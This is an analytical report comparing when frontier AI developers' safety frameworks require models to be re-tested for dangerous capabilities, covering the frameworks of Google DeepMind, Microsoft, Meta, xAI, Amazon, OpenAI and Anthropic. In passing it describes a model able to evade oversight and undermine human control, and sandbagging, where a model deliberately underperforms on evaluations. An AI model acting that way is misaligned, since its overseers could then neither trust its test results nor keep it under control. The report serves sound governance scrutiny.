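Version 3.1 is the newest version that Google DeepMind lists on its website. It was still the newest listed there in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

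The new version divides assessment into two stages. In the first, a "material capability change assessment," Google DeepMind examines an updated model's origin, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks. It usually does this after a post-training run. If the change is large enough, the company then does a "critical capability assessment," which includes the early warning evaluations.

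Google DeepMind now measures an update against the last checkpoint that went through a critical capability assessment, so small gains across several updates count together. This closes the gap in version 3.0 and is the most useful change to the trigger in any of the revisions.

But the company also made the trigger harder to meet. Under version 3.0, a material increase in performance was enough to require new tests because, the company explained, it might undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks. Under version 3.1, the company must also believe that the particular increase could undermine those reasons. A model could become much better at coding and translation, for instance, and not need new tests if the company saw no way for this to bring it near a dangerous level. This focuses testing on changes that could raise the risk, but it also means the company must predict what the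 tests would find before deciding whether to run them.

The glossary treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run". That definition made sense when most of a model's capabilities came from pretraining. But if SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, a developer using Google DeepMind's definition might treat all of them as versions of one model. Only the first would automatically need a full assessment. The others would almost certainly have qualified as material improvements, but the developer would have had to make that judgement.

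Google DeepMind may skip the critical capability assessment for a first release only if the external deployment is low-risk, such as one to a few trusted testers, and the governance function accepts the remaining risk.

### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than the critical levels and cover "significant" rather than "severe" harm. In a note added to the post by Flynn and colleagues in April 2026, the company said they would help it spot less extreme risks sooner. There are two:

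- **Weapons.** The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that do significant but not severe harm.
- **Stealth and situational awareness.** The model understands its circumstances and can avoid basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

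The second closely follows a critical level in version 3.0, which was included only as an illustration and had no consequences. Version 3.1 lowered that level's rank and attached consequences to it. Version 3.1 also dropped a higher level, for models stealthy enough to defeat even monitoring of their written reasoning.

Tracked levels mostly affect what happens after a test. A model that reaches one needs safeguards proportionate to the risk and an assessment of the remaining risk, but not the full safety case required at a critical level. Alert thresholds, by contrast, only indicate that a model is nearing a critical level. Google DeepMind checks for tracked and critical levels in the same round of tests, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections on each for weapons and for loss of control.

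Tracked levels can still affect the timing of assessments in two ways. An update that might take a model past a tracked level could undermine Google DeepMind's earlier reasons for accepting the model's risks, and so call for a full assessment that version 3.0 might not have required. And once a model reaches the stealth level, the company promises "periodic" assessments of the remaining misalignment risk, but doesn't specify how often.

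In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team welcomed the tracked levels as a way to manage risks before they become severe, and thought other companies should consider them. But the reviewer found the stealth level "notably vague" because it didn't indicate which tests would decide it, and pointed out that the company hadn't explained the difference between significant and severe harm from weapons. That difference affects when new evaluations are triggered, because the company can't judge whether an update is about to cross a threshold unless it knows where the threshold is.

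### A small update to Gemini

Suppose that in January Google DeepMind fully tests a Gemini model, finds it below every alert threshold, and releases it. It then releases an update from the same pretraining run every two months. Each update scores 3% higher on automated tests than the one before, so the fifth, in November, scores about 16% higher than the original.

| Version | First update, in March | Fifth update, in November |
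|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No test due until April | Rounds due in April, July and October |
| 2.0 | No test unless "regularly" means at least every two months | Probably at least one round, but the text sets no deadline |
| 3.0 | Probably none, since 3% is unlikely to be "material" | Possibly none, if each update is compared with the last |
| 3.1 | Probably none | A full assessment if 16% is "material" and could undermine the case for accepting the risks |

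The answer for March is much the same under every version. By November, the first version would have led to three rounds of tests if the company had met its aim, while version 3.1 might not have led to any.

If the January model was just below a critical level, a 3% gain might be enough to cross it. Google DeepMind's glossary gives reaching a new critical level as an example of a material increase, which suggests that even a small gain can count if its consequences are serious. But the main text treats the size of the gain and its consequences as separate conditions, so a 3% gain could be too small to meet the first.

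An update can also improve a model only slightly on average but a great deal in a dangerous subject. Version 3.1 allows for this problem by stating that the company "may" run lighter versions of its early warning evaluations to confirm that an update is still below the dangerous levels. Requiring these lighter tests for every update would take little work, because many of them are automated, and would greatly reduce the guesswork about whether an update is still below those levels.

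Someone at Google currently has to decide whether 3% or 16% is material. The GovAI reviewer objected that the framework's short governance section doesn't say who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also doesn't say when outside experts would see the evidence.

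## The rules of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, from February 2025

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon published their first safety frameworks in February 2025, the same month Google DeepMind dropped its fixed intervals. None of the four promised to retest models after a set rise in effective compute. Microsoft, and later Meta, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models to examine in the first place, rather than when to retest them. For repeat tests, the four companies rely on the calendar or on words such as "material" and "major".

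### Microsoft: a screening, then a deeper assessment

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) has two stages of assessment because the company designs many of its models for speed and efficiency rather than advanced capabilities.

The first stage is a "leading indicator assessment", in which Microsoft uses benchmarks to screen a model for six general abilities that it considers precursors of dangerous ones: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a benchmark that models have nearly mastered can't measure much further progress. Microsoft therefore has to keep replacing its benchmarks, which makes it harder to compare one year's screening with the next.

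Under the 2025 version of its framework, Microsoft screened any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or that it otherwise expected to have them. It also screened every model whose pretraining took more than 10²⁶ operations. Microsoft called the link between pretraining compute and performance imperfect, and planned to revisit this threshold as training became more efficient.

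A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using about 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below the threshold. Microsoft's other condition could still apply to the newer model, but only if the company expected it to be unusually capable.

Microsoft screens a model during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and then at least every six months. If the model shows frontier capabilities, it gets a "deeper capability assessment". Evaluators try to draw out the model's full abilities, then rate it low, medium, high or critical for each kind of danger. Under the 2025 version of the framework, Microsoft also repeated this deeper assessment at least every six months.

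Under Microsoft's definition, a model had frontier capabilities if it performed significantly better than the best existing models in one of the six abilities, or better than them in most of the six. A model that only matched another company's best model would not have met this definition, even if that company's model was dangerous.

Under the current version, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), Microsoft screens any model that falls under the frontier AI laws of the European Union, California or New York. Outsiders can look up what those laws cover, whereas they couldn't check how capable Microsoft expected a model to be. But Microsoft no longer has to screen a model just because it expects the model to be unusually capable.

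Microsoft also added a rule for fine-tuning its own and other companies' models. Microsoft screens a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used more than a third as much compute as training the base model. If it doesn't know how much compute another company's frontier model took, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold for fine-tuning is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

A third is a very high threshold. Most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues reviewed would fall far below it, and the extra training that produced the first reasoning models probably would too. If Microsoft gave another company's model that kind of training, the fine-tuning rule wouldn't require a screening, although one of the laws might. Microsoft also doesn't specify whether it adds up several rounds of fine-tuning, which would put two rounds of 20% each over the threshold.

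The other important change is that Microsoft now repeats the deeper assessment only after "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile", instead of every six months. Its two examples are letting customers fine-tune the model and significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous ability. Microsoft explained in its change log that it wanted to match "emerging industry standards". Google DeepMind had switched to material changes as its trigger a few months earlier.

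This leaves only the six-month screening to catch everything else, such as better agent software that users have built around an unchanged model. The screening measures general abilities, so it could miss a gain limited to one field, for example virology. Microsoft has also dropped its definition of frontier capabilities, although those capabilities still determine whether a screened model gets its first deeper assessment.

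At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment. Experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve outside evaluators. Microsoft doesn't specify who judges whether a change is material.

### Meta: expectations and threat scenarios

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) applied to future models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Before each model existed, staff described its expected abilities, its intended uses and the compute needed. They then chose a "reference class" of comparable models, made by Meta or by others.

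During development, Meta compared the model's performance with these expectations. For example, if the reference class scored about 60% on a coding benchmark and a checkpoint of the new model reached 75%, that would be a reason for further evaluations, though Meta didn't specify how large the difference had to be. If Meta expected a model to go well beyond the current frontier, it would look for new dangers in advance.

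Meta also looked for specific abilities that it had identified through threat modelling, which works like this:

1. Meta chooses a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill.
2. Its staff and outside experts work out "threat scenarios", the ways in which someone could use a model to bring that outcome about.
3. They list the "enabling capabilities" the model would need.
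4. Evaluators test for those capabilities. If the model has all of them, further tests examine whether it could "uniquely enable" the scenario.

Meta would typically test a model for cybersecurity risks once it was good enough at coding. This focuses testing on the abilities that matter, and a model can trigger more tests however little compute it used. But Meta set no fixed interval between tests and didn't publish the full list of these enabling capabilities. A "leadership team" decided whether to ask for more tests or approve a release.

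On April 7, 2026, Meta replaced this document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which kept the reference class and threat modelling and added a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Unlike Microsoft's old figure, the threshold counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A model below the threshold still counts as "Frontier AI" if it is reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also counts if it is at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

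That last condition closes the gap in Microsoft's 2025 definition, because it can cover a new model that is no better than a dangerous one. Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as its main test of high risk. Under the old wording, Meta could have argued that its model enabled nothing unique if a rival's model offered the same help. But Meta also softened its measure for critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

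Meta now specifies some scores that trigger further testing. If a model solves 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten tries at each, Meta has to test it on more realistic attacks on networks or large programs. Until those tests are complete, Meta provisionally rates the model as high risk and doesn't deploy it in that setting. The trigger is fairly cautious, because a model that succeeded on only about 13% of tries would reach it if all the challenges in a category were equally hard and each try independent (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

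The new framework also requires a "preparedness report", which describes the evaluations and safeguards, in connection with certain releases:

- a frontier model that Meta has pretrained from scratch
- a significant update that used substantially more compute than the last version with a published report, or that has crossed a risk threshold
- an existing model with significant changes that materially increase dangerous abilities, such as new tools, agent software or the ability to process images

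Meta's compute rule uses the last reported version as the comparison model, which is a good choice because small updates are counted together. Suppose that version took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in total, and each of three later updates adds 2 × 10²⁵. By the third, the total has risen by 30%, and Meta has to judge that whole increase rather than just the latest step. But Meta doesn't say whether 30% is "substantial".

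Meta is less strict about other changes. It presumes that a model with "non-material" changes has the same risk level as before, even if those changes increase its dangerous abilities. Meta doesn't say whether it compares each updated model with the original or with the previous version, so a series of small gains might never lead to a new rating.

If a model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier releases or trials, Meta now does a preliminary assessment before trying it on a small percentage of its users. Meta also promises to update a published report after a major incident, or if it releases the weights of a previously closed model. Releasing the weights lets anyone fine-tune the model, so the earlier assessment may no longer apply even though the release itself doesn't make the model more capable. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk are now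 responsible for these decisions.

### xAI: from unfinished benchmarks to an annual assessment

xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, reported that SpaceX covered Grok's legal risks in its filing for a public share offering. The current framework still appears under xAI's name.

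xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated February 10, applied only to future models that weren't yet in development. The company intended to run them through a set of benchmarks before public deployment, but it hadn't chosen the passing scores. For one set of hacking challenges, it gave the threshold as "X%" with 30% as an example. xAI named no model change that would require another round, and set no interval. It promised an updated version within three months.

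xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the first version no longer marked as a draft, is dated August 20, more than six months later. It set two actual thresholds. To be fit for deployment, a system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half the cases on an honesty benchmark.

These thresholds measure how a model behaves, so they can't show whether it has become more capable. A new Grok model could know far more about pathogens than the last one and still answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, because xAI had trained it to refuse or had added a filter. xAI also used other benchmarks to measure dangerous knowledge, but didn't say how much a score had to rise before it would test further. It planned to reassess the risk of cyberattacks "in future releases", and to share benchmark results with "relevant audiences"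 on "new major releases".

On December 30, 2025, xAI updated its framework and renamed it the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). It added that its reviews before deployment included benchmark results and the effectiveness of safeguards. It also promised to adapt the framework "before major new capabilities are launched", but that promise didn't commit it to testing the model again.

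The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on June 30, 2026. It is the first in which xAI names a model change as a trigger. The company will do a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It "may" also run smaller evaluations at four points:

- when it releases an updated model
- after a serious incident
- if the way people use the model, or its integration into xAI's systems, materially increases the risk
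- if xAI has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk have materially changed

The word "may" makes all four optional. But in another passage, xAI requires evaluations before it releases its models to the public. If that covers updated models, xAI must evaluate every one, and the optional trigger is redundant. If it covers only new models, xAI could update Grok for most of a year without testing it again. At the growth rate Anthropic assumed for pretrained models in 2024, effective compute would rise almost twelvefold between annual assessments.

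In the 2026 version, xAI removed the two numerical thresholds from 2025. It now compares each risk with "risk tiers" and makes an overall judgement. It makes "risk owners" responsible for particular risks, but doesn't say who makes the final decision.

### Amazon: new frontier models and major updates

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers timing the most briefly of the four and appears unchanged since February 2025. Amazon promises to evaluate new frontier models during training and before deployment, and to re-evaluate a deployed model before a major update that could meaningfully enhance its underlying capabilities.

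Amazon doesn't define "frontier model" or give a compute threshold. It refers only to models that become riskier as they "scale in size and capability". Its practice gives some indication of which models it means. In July 2025, it published *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*, about its most capable model at the time. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, which the OECD publishes, Amazon wrote that it used its safety framework to classify risks in its Nova models generally, which suggests a broader scope. Neither document makes clear whether a small, cheap Nova model would need the full set of tests.

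Amazon must test an update before it reaches customers if the update is "major" and could "meaningfully" improve the model. The word "could" makes the rule stricter, because Amazon has to test even an update that may turn out to add very little. But Amazon, like Google DeepMind, has to guess an update's effect to decide whether to measure it. In a report to the OECD, Amazon repeated the promise with "materially" in place of "meaningfully", and it gives no numerical threshold for either word.

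Amazon also doesn't name a comparison model or set a time limit, so a series of minor updates might never lead to a new evaluation.

If a model crosses one of Amazon's capability thresholds, the evaluators report to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's development, the Chief Security Officer and the company's lawyers. Amazon's senior leadership then approves the safeguards and decides whether to launch. The framework doesn't specify who decides whether an update is major.

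### The four rules compared

The table gives the latest version of each framework.

| Company and version | Models covered | First evaluation | Repeat evaluation | Who decides on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Models under frontier AI laws, and models whose fine-tuning used over a third of the base model's compute | Screening during and after training; deeper assessment if the model shows "frontier capabilities" | Screening at least every six months; deeper assessment after "material changes" | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
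| Meta, April 2026 | Models likely to be more capable in a dangerous area, or trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | During development, as abilities appear | After "significant" changes or a "substantial" rise in compute | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI, June 2026 | "Frontier models", such as Grok | Before wider deployment | Full assessment at least yearly; smaller ones "may" follow an update | Not specified |
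| Amazon, February 2025 | "Frontier models", undefined | During training and before deployment | Before "major" updates that could "meaningfully" improve the model | Senior leadership |

METR's December 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon addressed the frequency of evaluations. The three companies that did not were xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA. This was true of xAI's August 2025 framework, but xAI has since added an annual assessment. METR recorded only whether a policy addressed the subject, so Microsoft, which then repeated both of its assessments every six months, received the same credit as Amazon, which set no interval.

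In the Future of Life Institute's more recent Summer 2026 index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. These overall grades combine six areas, so they don't measure how well either company times its tests.

Meta's promise of a report for each frontier model it has pretrained from scratch is the easiest rule for outsiders to check, because they can see whether a report accompanies the release. However, Meta decides whether a model below the compute threshold counts as frontier. Amazon also promises to publish safety information when it launches a frontier model, but without a definition, nobody can prove that a missing evaluation broke the promise.

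Microsoft's six-month trigger and xAI's one-year trigger are precise, but outsiders can check them only if the companies publish the dates of their assessments. xAI promises to document its results, but that doesn't require publishing them. The compute thresholds are also precise, but developers often keep their compute figures secret. The remaining triggers depend on undefined words, so even someone with all the test results couldn't be certain whether a company had broken its rule.

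The four companies' rules differ even on a simple change, such as connecting a released model to a web browser and letting it run code, with no further training. Meta specifically lists new tools among the changes that can require a new report, provided they materially increase dangerous abilities. Microsoft's next six-month screening should detect the improvement, but a deeper assessment depends on whether Microsoft considers the change material. xAI may run a smaller evaluation if the integration materially increases the risk. Amazon could argue that no new evaluation is due, because the tools haven't changed the model's "underlying capabilities".

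## OpenAI's "covered deployments", from April 2025

OpenAI dropped its doubling rule on April 15, 2025, when it published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*. It now tests "covered deployments", which are new or updated deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses.

A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, and the risk that remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

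OpenAI sets six thresholds, a High and a Critical level for each of three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in biology if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical level if, for example, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

A deployment falls outside the general rule if the model has no realistic chance of reaching any of the six thresholds, or if OpenAI has already documented safeguards for the thresholds it could reach. Suppose OpenAI has a Safeguards Report for High capability in biology, then builds a somewhat better model that is still far from the Critical level and from every threshold in the other two areas. Under the general rule, the new model doesn't need testing, even if it would be more useful to an attacker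 than the old one.

The rule also doesn't cover dangers that have no threshold. In version 2, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear weapons and self-replication to a list of "Research Categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical levels. A model that improved only in those areas wouldn't trigger the rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), objected most strongly to dropping persuasion, because a model that could talk people into almost anything could also convince them that it was harmless. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), thought OpenAI was right to drop it.

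### The four examples

OpenAI illustrates the rule with four kinds of covered deployment.

One kind of covered deployment is any frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, such as o1 or o3. OpenAI doesn't define "frontier model", but applying this part of the rule doesn't require measuring a change, and outsiders can see when a release happens. This part is also broader than the general rule, because it covers a frontier model even if existing safeguards already deal with its risks.

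Another example is any agentic system that substantially advances the "capability frontier", including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI could build such a system by putting new agent software around a model it has already tested. It's unclear whether the frontier means OpenAI's own best systems or anyone's. If it means anyone's, and a rival were well ahead, an agent could be a large advance for OpenAI without advancing the frontier. Stein-Perlman nevertheless welcomed how widely these two examples apply.

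OpenAI also covers significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, if they mean that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Examples include letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding major features. These changes matter because many safeguards work only while OpenAI runs the model itself. It can't monitor requests, block dangerous answers or ban users once somebody has downloaded a copy. OpenAI also says its evaluators should fine-tune a model when testing it if they expect the weights to become public.

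Mowshowitz concluded that an assessment can clear a model only under specific conditions, such as no fine-tuning and a particular set of safeguards, and that OpenAI has to test again if those conditions change. He wanted the company to write out the conditions each time.

The last example is an incremental update or a distilled model with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that if the original model was below the High level, a distilled, fine-tuned or compressed version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly.

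### How this differs from a compute interval

Unlike a compute interval, which measures how far a model has moved from an earlier one, OpenAI's general rule depends on how close the model might be to a danger threshold, so it needs no comparison model. If OpenAI judges each update afresh, small updates can't avoid new evaluations merely because each is only slightly better than the last. As models approach a danger threshold, smaller changes can also trigger new evaluations.

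| Change | Rule based on a doubling of effective compute | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A new frontier model for release, with 1.8 times the effective compute of the last tested model | No test due | Covered |
| An update with 1.1 times the effective compute of a model just below High in biology | No test due | Covered, because it could plausibly reach the threshold |
| Customers gain the ability to fine-tune an existing model | No test due | Covered, if the earlier reports no longer apply |
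| A small model with three times the effective compute of its predecessor, but far below every threshold | Test due | Probably not covered |

Version 2 gives better answers in all four cases, but it relies much more on judgement. OpenAI doesn't say what probability counts as a "plausible chance". Suppose it treats anything below 5% as implausible, and releases ten updates untested, each with a 4% chance of having reached a threshold. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one update has reached a threshold is about 34% (1 − 0.96¹⁰).

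OpenAI needs good forecasts to make such judgements well, but Stein-Perlman found that version 2 hardly mentions forecasting, and considered the 2023 framework better on this. The thresholds are also loosely worded. He pointed out that the High level in biology doesn't specify whether the model has to help 0.01% of novices or all of them. A company that assumes it means all novices could find it implausible that a model would reach the threshold, and so skip tests that it would run if it assumed 0.01%.

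The rule also sets no schedule for retesting. It applies only to new or updated deployments, so if users build much better agent software around an unchanged model, the rule doesn't require another test. But OpenAI promises to watch for better elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations "as needed". Microsoft's six-month screening, though limited, would require someone to look at the model again.

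### Two tiers of testing

Once a deployment counts as covered, OpenAI follows these steps:

1. Evaluators run "scalable evaluations", automated tests of abilities that stand in for the dangerous one. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold.
2. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.
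3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, hasn't crossed one, or needs a "deep dive".
4. In a deep dive, specialists gather stronger evidence. They might try to misuse the model themselves, study whether it helps people in a real laboratory, or hand it to outside evaluators.

OpenAI runs the automated tests with the model's most capable settings, the best available agent software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to the weapon's release, and include tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work.

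No test score is decisive by itself. If a model stays below every indicative threshold, the group may clear it without a deep dive. If it exceeds one, the group makes an overall judgement that takes into account how reliable the test is. The group can choose whether to order a deep dive even when the automated results suggest that a model is near a Critical threshold.

Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI has to automate much of its testing, but called it "super unwise" to rely on automated tests alone anywhere near the borderline. This criticism is persuasive because, although a deep dive takes the most effort, the extra evidence is most likely to change the decision when a model is borderline. If deep dives were mandatory only for borderline models, the group could still skip them for weaker ones.

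Stein-Perlman was concerned about the lack of a safety buffer. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but Stein-Perlman replied that the purpose of the tests is to find an upper bound. Evaluators can estimate one by adding a margin for possible gains from better elicitation. He also noted that OpenAI had rushed tests in the past to finish them before a release. He argued that if the company isn't willing to delay releases, having a buffer would be better than insisting on completing every test beforehand.

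### The problem of unexpected gains

The example about incremental updates is circular. OpenAI has to measure an update to find out that it is unexpectedly capable, but the framework requires the dangerous-capability tests only for deployments that already count as covered. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to run the tests that would reveal a gain nobody suspects. Forecasts can't solve this, because an unexpected gain is one they missed.

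Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, quick tests helped determine whether a model needed the full assessment. OpenAI also has quick tests, but it judges whether a deployment is covered before it has to use them.

OpenAI's assumption about distilled and compressed models is usually sensible, since a smaller copy tends to be weaker than the original. Fine-tuning is less predictable and can greatly improve a small model, as it did with Toolformer. The footnote's exemption has also narrowed as OpenAI's models have improved, because it applies only to versions of models that were below the High level.

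The simplest way to avoid this circularity is to run the automated tests on every update, whether or not it seems to need them. OpenAI built the tests to keep up with frequent releases, but version 2 doesn't require them for updates that the company considers not covered.

An invented example shows how much the automated tests could help. Suppose that two in every hundred updates contain an unexpected, dangerous jump, and that the tests catch 90% of these jumps and falsely flag 5% of the harmless updates. Out of a hundred updates, the tests would flag about seven, roughly two of them dangerous. Experts would then examine seven models closely instead of a hundred, and OpenAI would miss a dangerous jump in one of every 500 updates, rather than one of every 50 if it checked none.

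Real tests would probably do worse than this for several reasons:

- They measure substitutes for the dangerous ability. If the tests leave out some important skill, they will miss a gain in that skill in every update, not just in one out of ten.
- They aren't entirely cheap. OpenAI may have to train a separate version of each update that doesn't refuse.
- A model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's proposed answer is to find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true ability.

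Regular deep dives would reveal some of what the automated tests miss. OpenAI calls these checks "periodic" but sets no interval. Automated tests can therefore solve most of the circularity problem if OpenAI runs them on everything and keeps checking them against better evidence, but Version 2 leaves both to OpenAI's discretion.

### Who settles doubtful cases

When it is unclear whether a model is covered, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. The rules of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon don't name anyone to decide whether a change is "material" or "major".

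But the group can only settle doubts that someone brings to it, and the framework doesn't require a product team to ask if the team is confident that an update is too minor to count. Requiring staff to send the group a short list of all the updates they had treated as uncovered would close this gap with little extra work. Currently, any employee can report a suspected violation and ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation.

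OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so the group isn't independent of leadership. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release a model. OpenAI says its leadership can act without the group's participation, so that the group can't block a decision by delaying it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

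Both critics doubted that these arrangements would restrain OpenAI. Mowshowitz wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board each to have a veto, and concluded that in practice the decision belongs to Sam Altman, the chief executive. Stein-Perlman expected OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wanted, and didn't think the advisory group or the board would successfully object. Both based their doubts on their view of the company's past behaviour as well as on the text, but little in the text contradicts them.

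### What OpenAI said about the change

OpenAI gave four reasons for revising the framework. More capable models would need safeguards that took longer to plan. Reasoning models had made it possible to release improvements more often and with less training. More companies were building frontier models, so sharing safety methods mattered more. And OpenAI had learned from another year of testing.

The point about reasoning models is the most relevant to the trigger, because a rule based on compute can miss their gains. That is a good reason to add other triggers but a weaker reason to remove the doubling rule, which could have stayed as a minimum for large training runs.

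OpenAI didn't make that argument in the framework, because it didn't acknowledge the removal. The change log at the end of version 2 has twelve entries, which cover changes as small as giving less priority to safety drills, but none mentions the twofold interval or the new definition of what to test. The accompanying announcement didn't mention the removal either. It presented the automated tests as a way to support "more frequent testing". The log is headed as a list of key changes, so it may not be meant to be complete, but replacing the only numerical trigger was surely a key change.

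Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete. But neither he nor Stein-Perlman discussed the missing interval in their reviews, although Mowshowitz had praised the interval in 2023. A reader could have found the omission only by comparing the two versions. OpenAI released o3, its first model under the new version, almost immediately afterwards.

### Still in force in December 2026

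Version 2 was still OpenAI's current framework in early December 2026. The company had expected to update it before any of its models reached a Critical threshold, but on September 1, 2026, OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, using the levels set in April 2025.

By then, OpenAI was revising the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said the revised framework would bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, but didn't say whether it would change the definition of a covered deployment or restore a fixed interval.

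OpenAI has also added rules outside the framework. In November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it described a process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. Because these reviews are tied to stages, they don't depend on anyone noticing a gain in capability. It is less clear how the process applies to updates of a model that has already passed every stage.

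OpenAI's models have already reached most of version 2's thresholds, a problem the new version will also have to address. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still uses version 2's categories and levels. The company rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two areas, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. That leaves a successor only two of the six thresholds to reach: Critical in biology and chemistry, and Critical in AI self-improvement.

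There is no level above Critical, so a successor could be far better at hacking than Astra and still not meet the general rule on those grounds, unless OpenAI decided that Astra's Safeguards Report didn't address the greater risk. The company would still have to test the successor if it were a frontier model for public release. For an incremental update, the decision would again depend on whether somebody had noticed the improvement.

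## Anthropic's third policy, 2026: scheduled risk reports and "significantly more capable" models

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy the last fixed rules for when to run tests. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer requires tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or sets a six-month limit on testing. Instead, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it released a model it judged "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report.

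### Deadlines for reports instead of tests

The three-to-six-month schedule applies only to publishing Risk Reports, and the policy no longer sets an interval for running tests. For each model in a report, Anthropic has to document its evaluations, their results and any other evidence it considered, but it doesn't have to repeat the evaluations. If it tests a model at release in January, it can cite the same results in June and again in December.

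The second policy required a new comprehensive assessment after six months of improvements in prompts and tools, even if the model itself had not changed. Anthropic now has to reassess the risk in each report and should take better elicitation into account, but it can do this by argument, without running a test. It promises only to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and gives capability evaluations as an example.

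The third policy also drops the second policy's forecasts of future test scores. Anthropic now has to describe only how it plans to keep monitoring and reducing the risks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wanted the company to assess the risks of future models as well, though he mostly accepted the omission because the August 2026 report was already 186 pages long.

Anthropic gave two reasons related to testing. It said it couldn't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It also wanted to assess capabilities, threats and safeguards together, because a capability test alone doesn't show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. These are good reasons to write Risk Reports, but Anthropic could have written the reports and also kept a minimum testing interval.

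Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. That may justify dropping a promise to pause, but it is a weak reason to drop a testing schedule, which burdens a company far less.

The new schedule is easier to check than the old promise to assess models "routinely", because anyone can see whether six months have passed without a Risk Report. Anthropic published the first report in February 2026 and the second by August 14, so it met its first deadline. The next is due by mid-February 2027.

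### What counts as significant

Anthropic doesn't define "significantly more capable" and determines for itself whether a model qualifies. Unlike the second policy's "notably more capable", the new phrase has no number, unit or list of tests.

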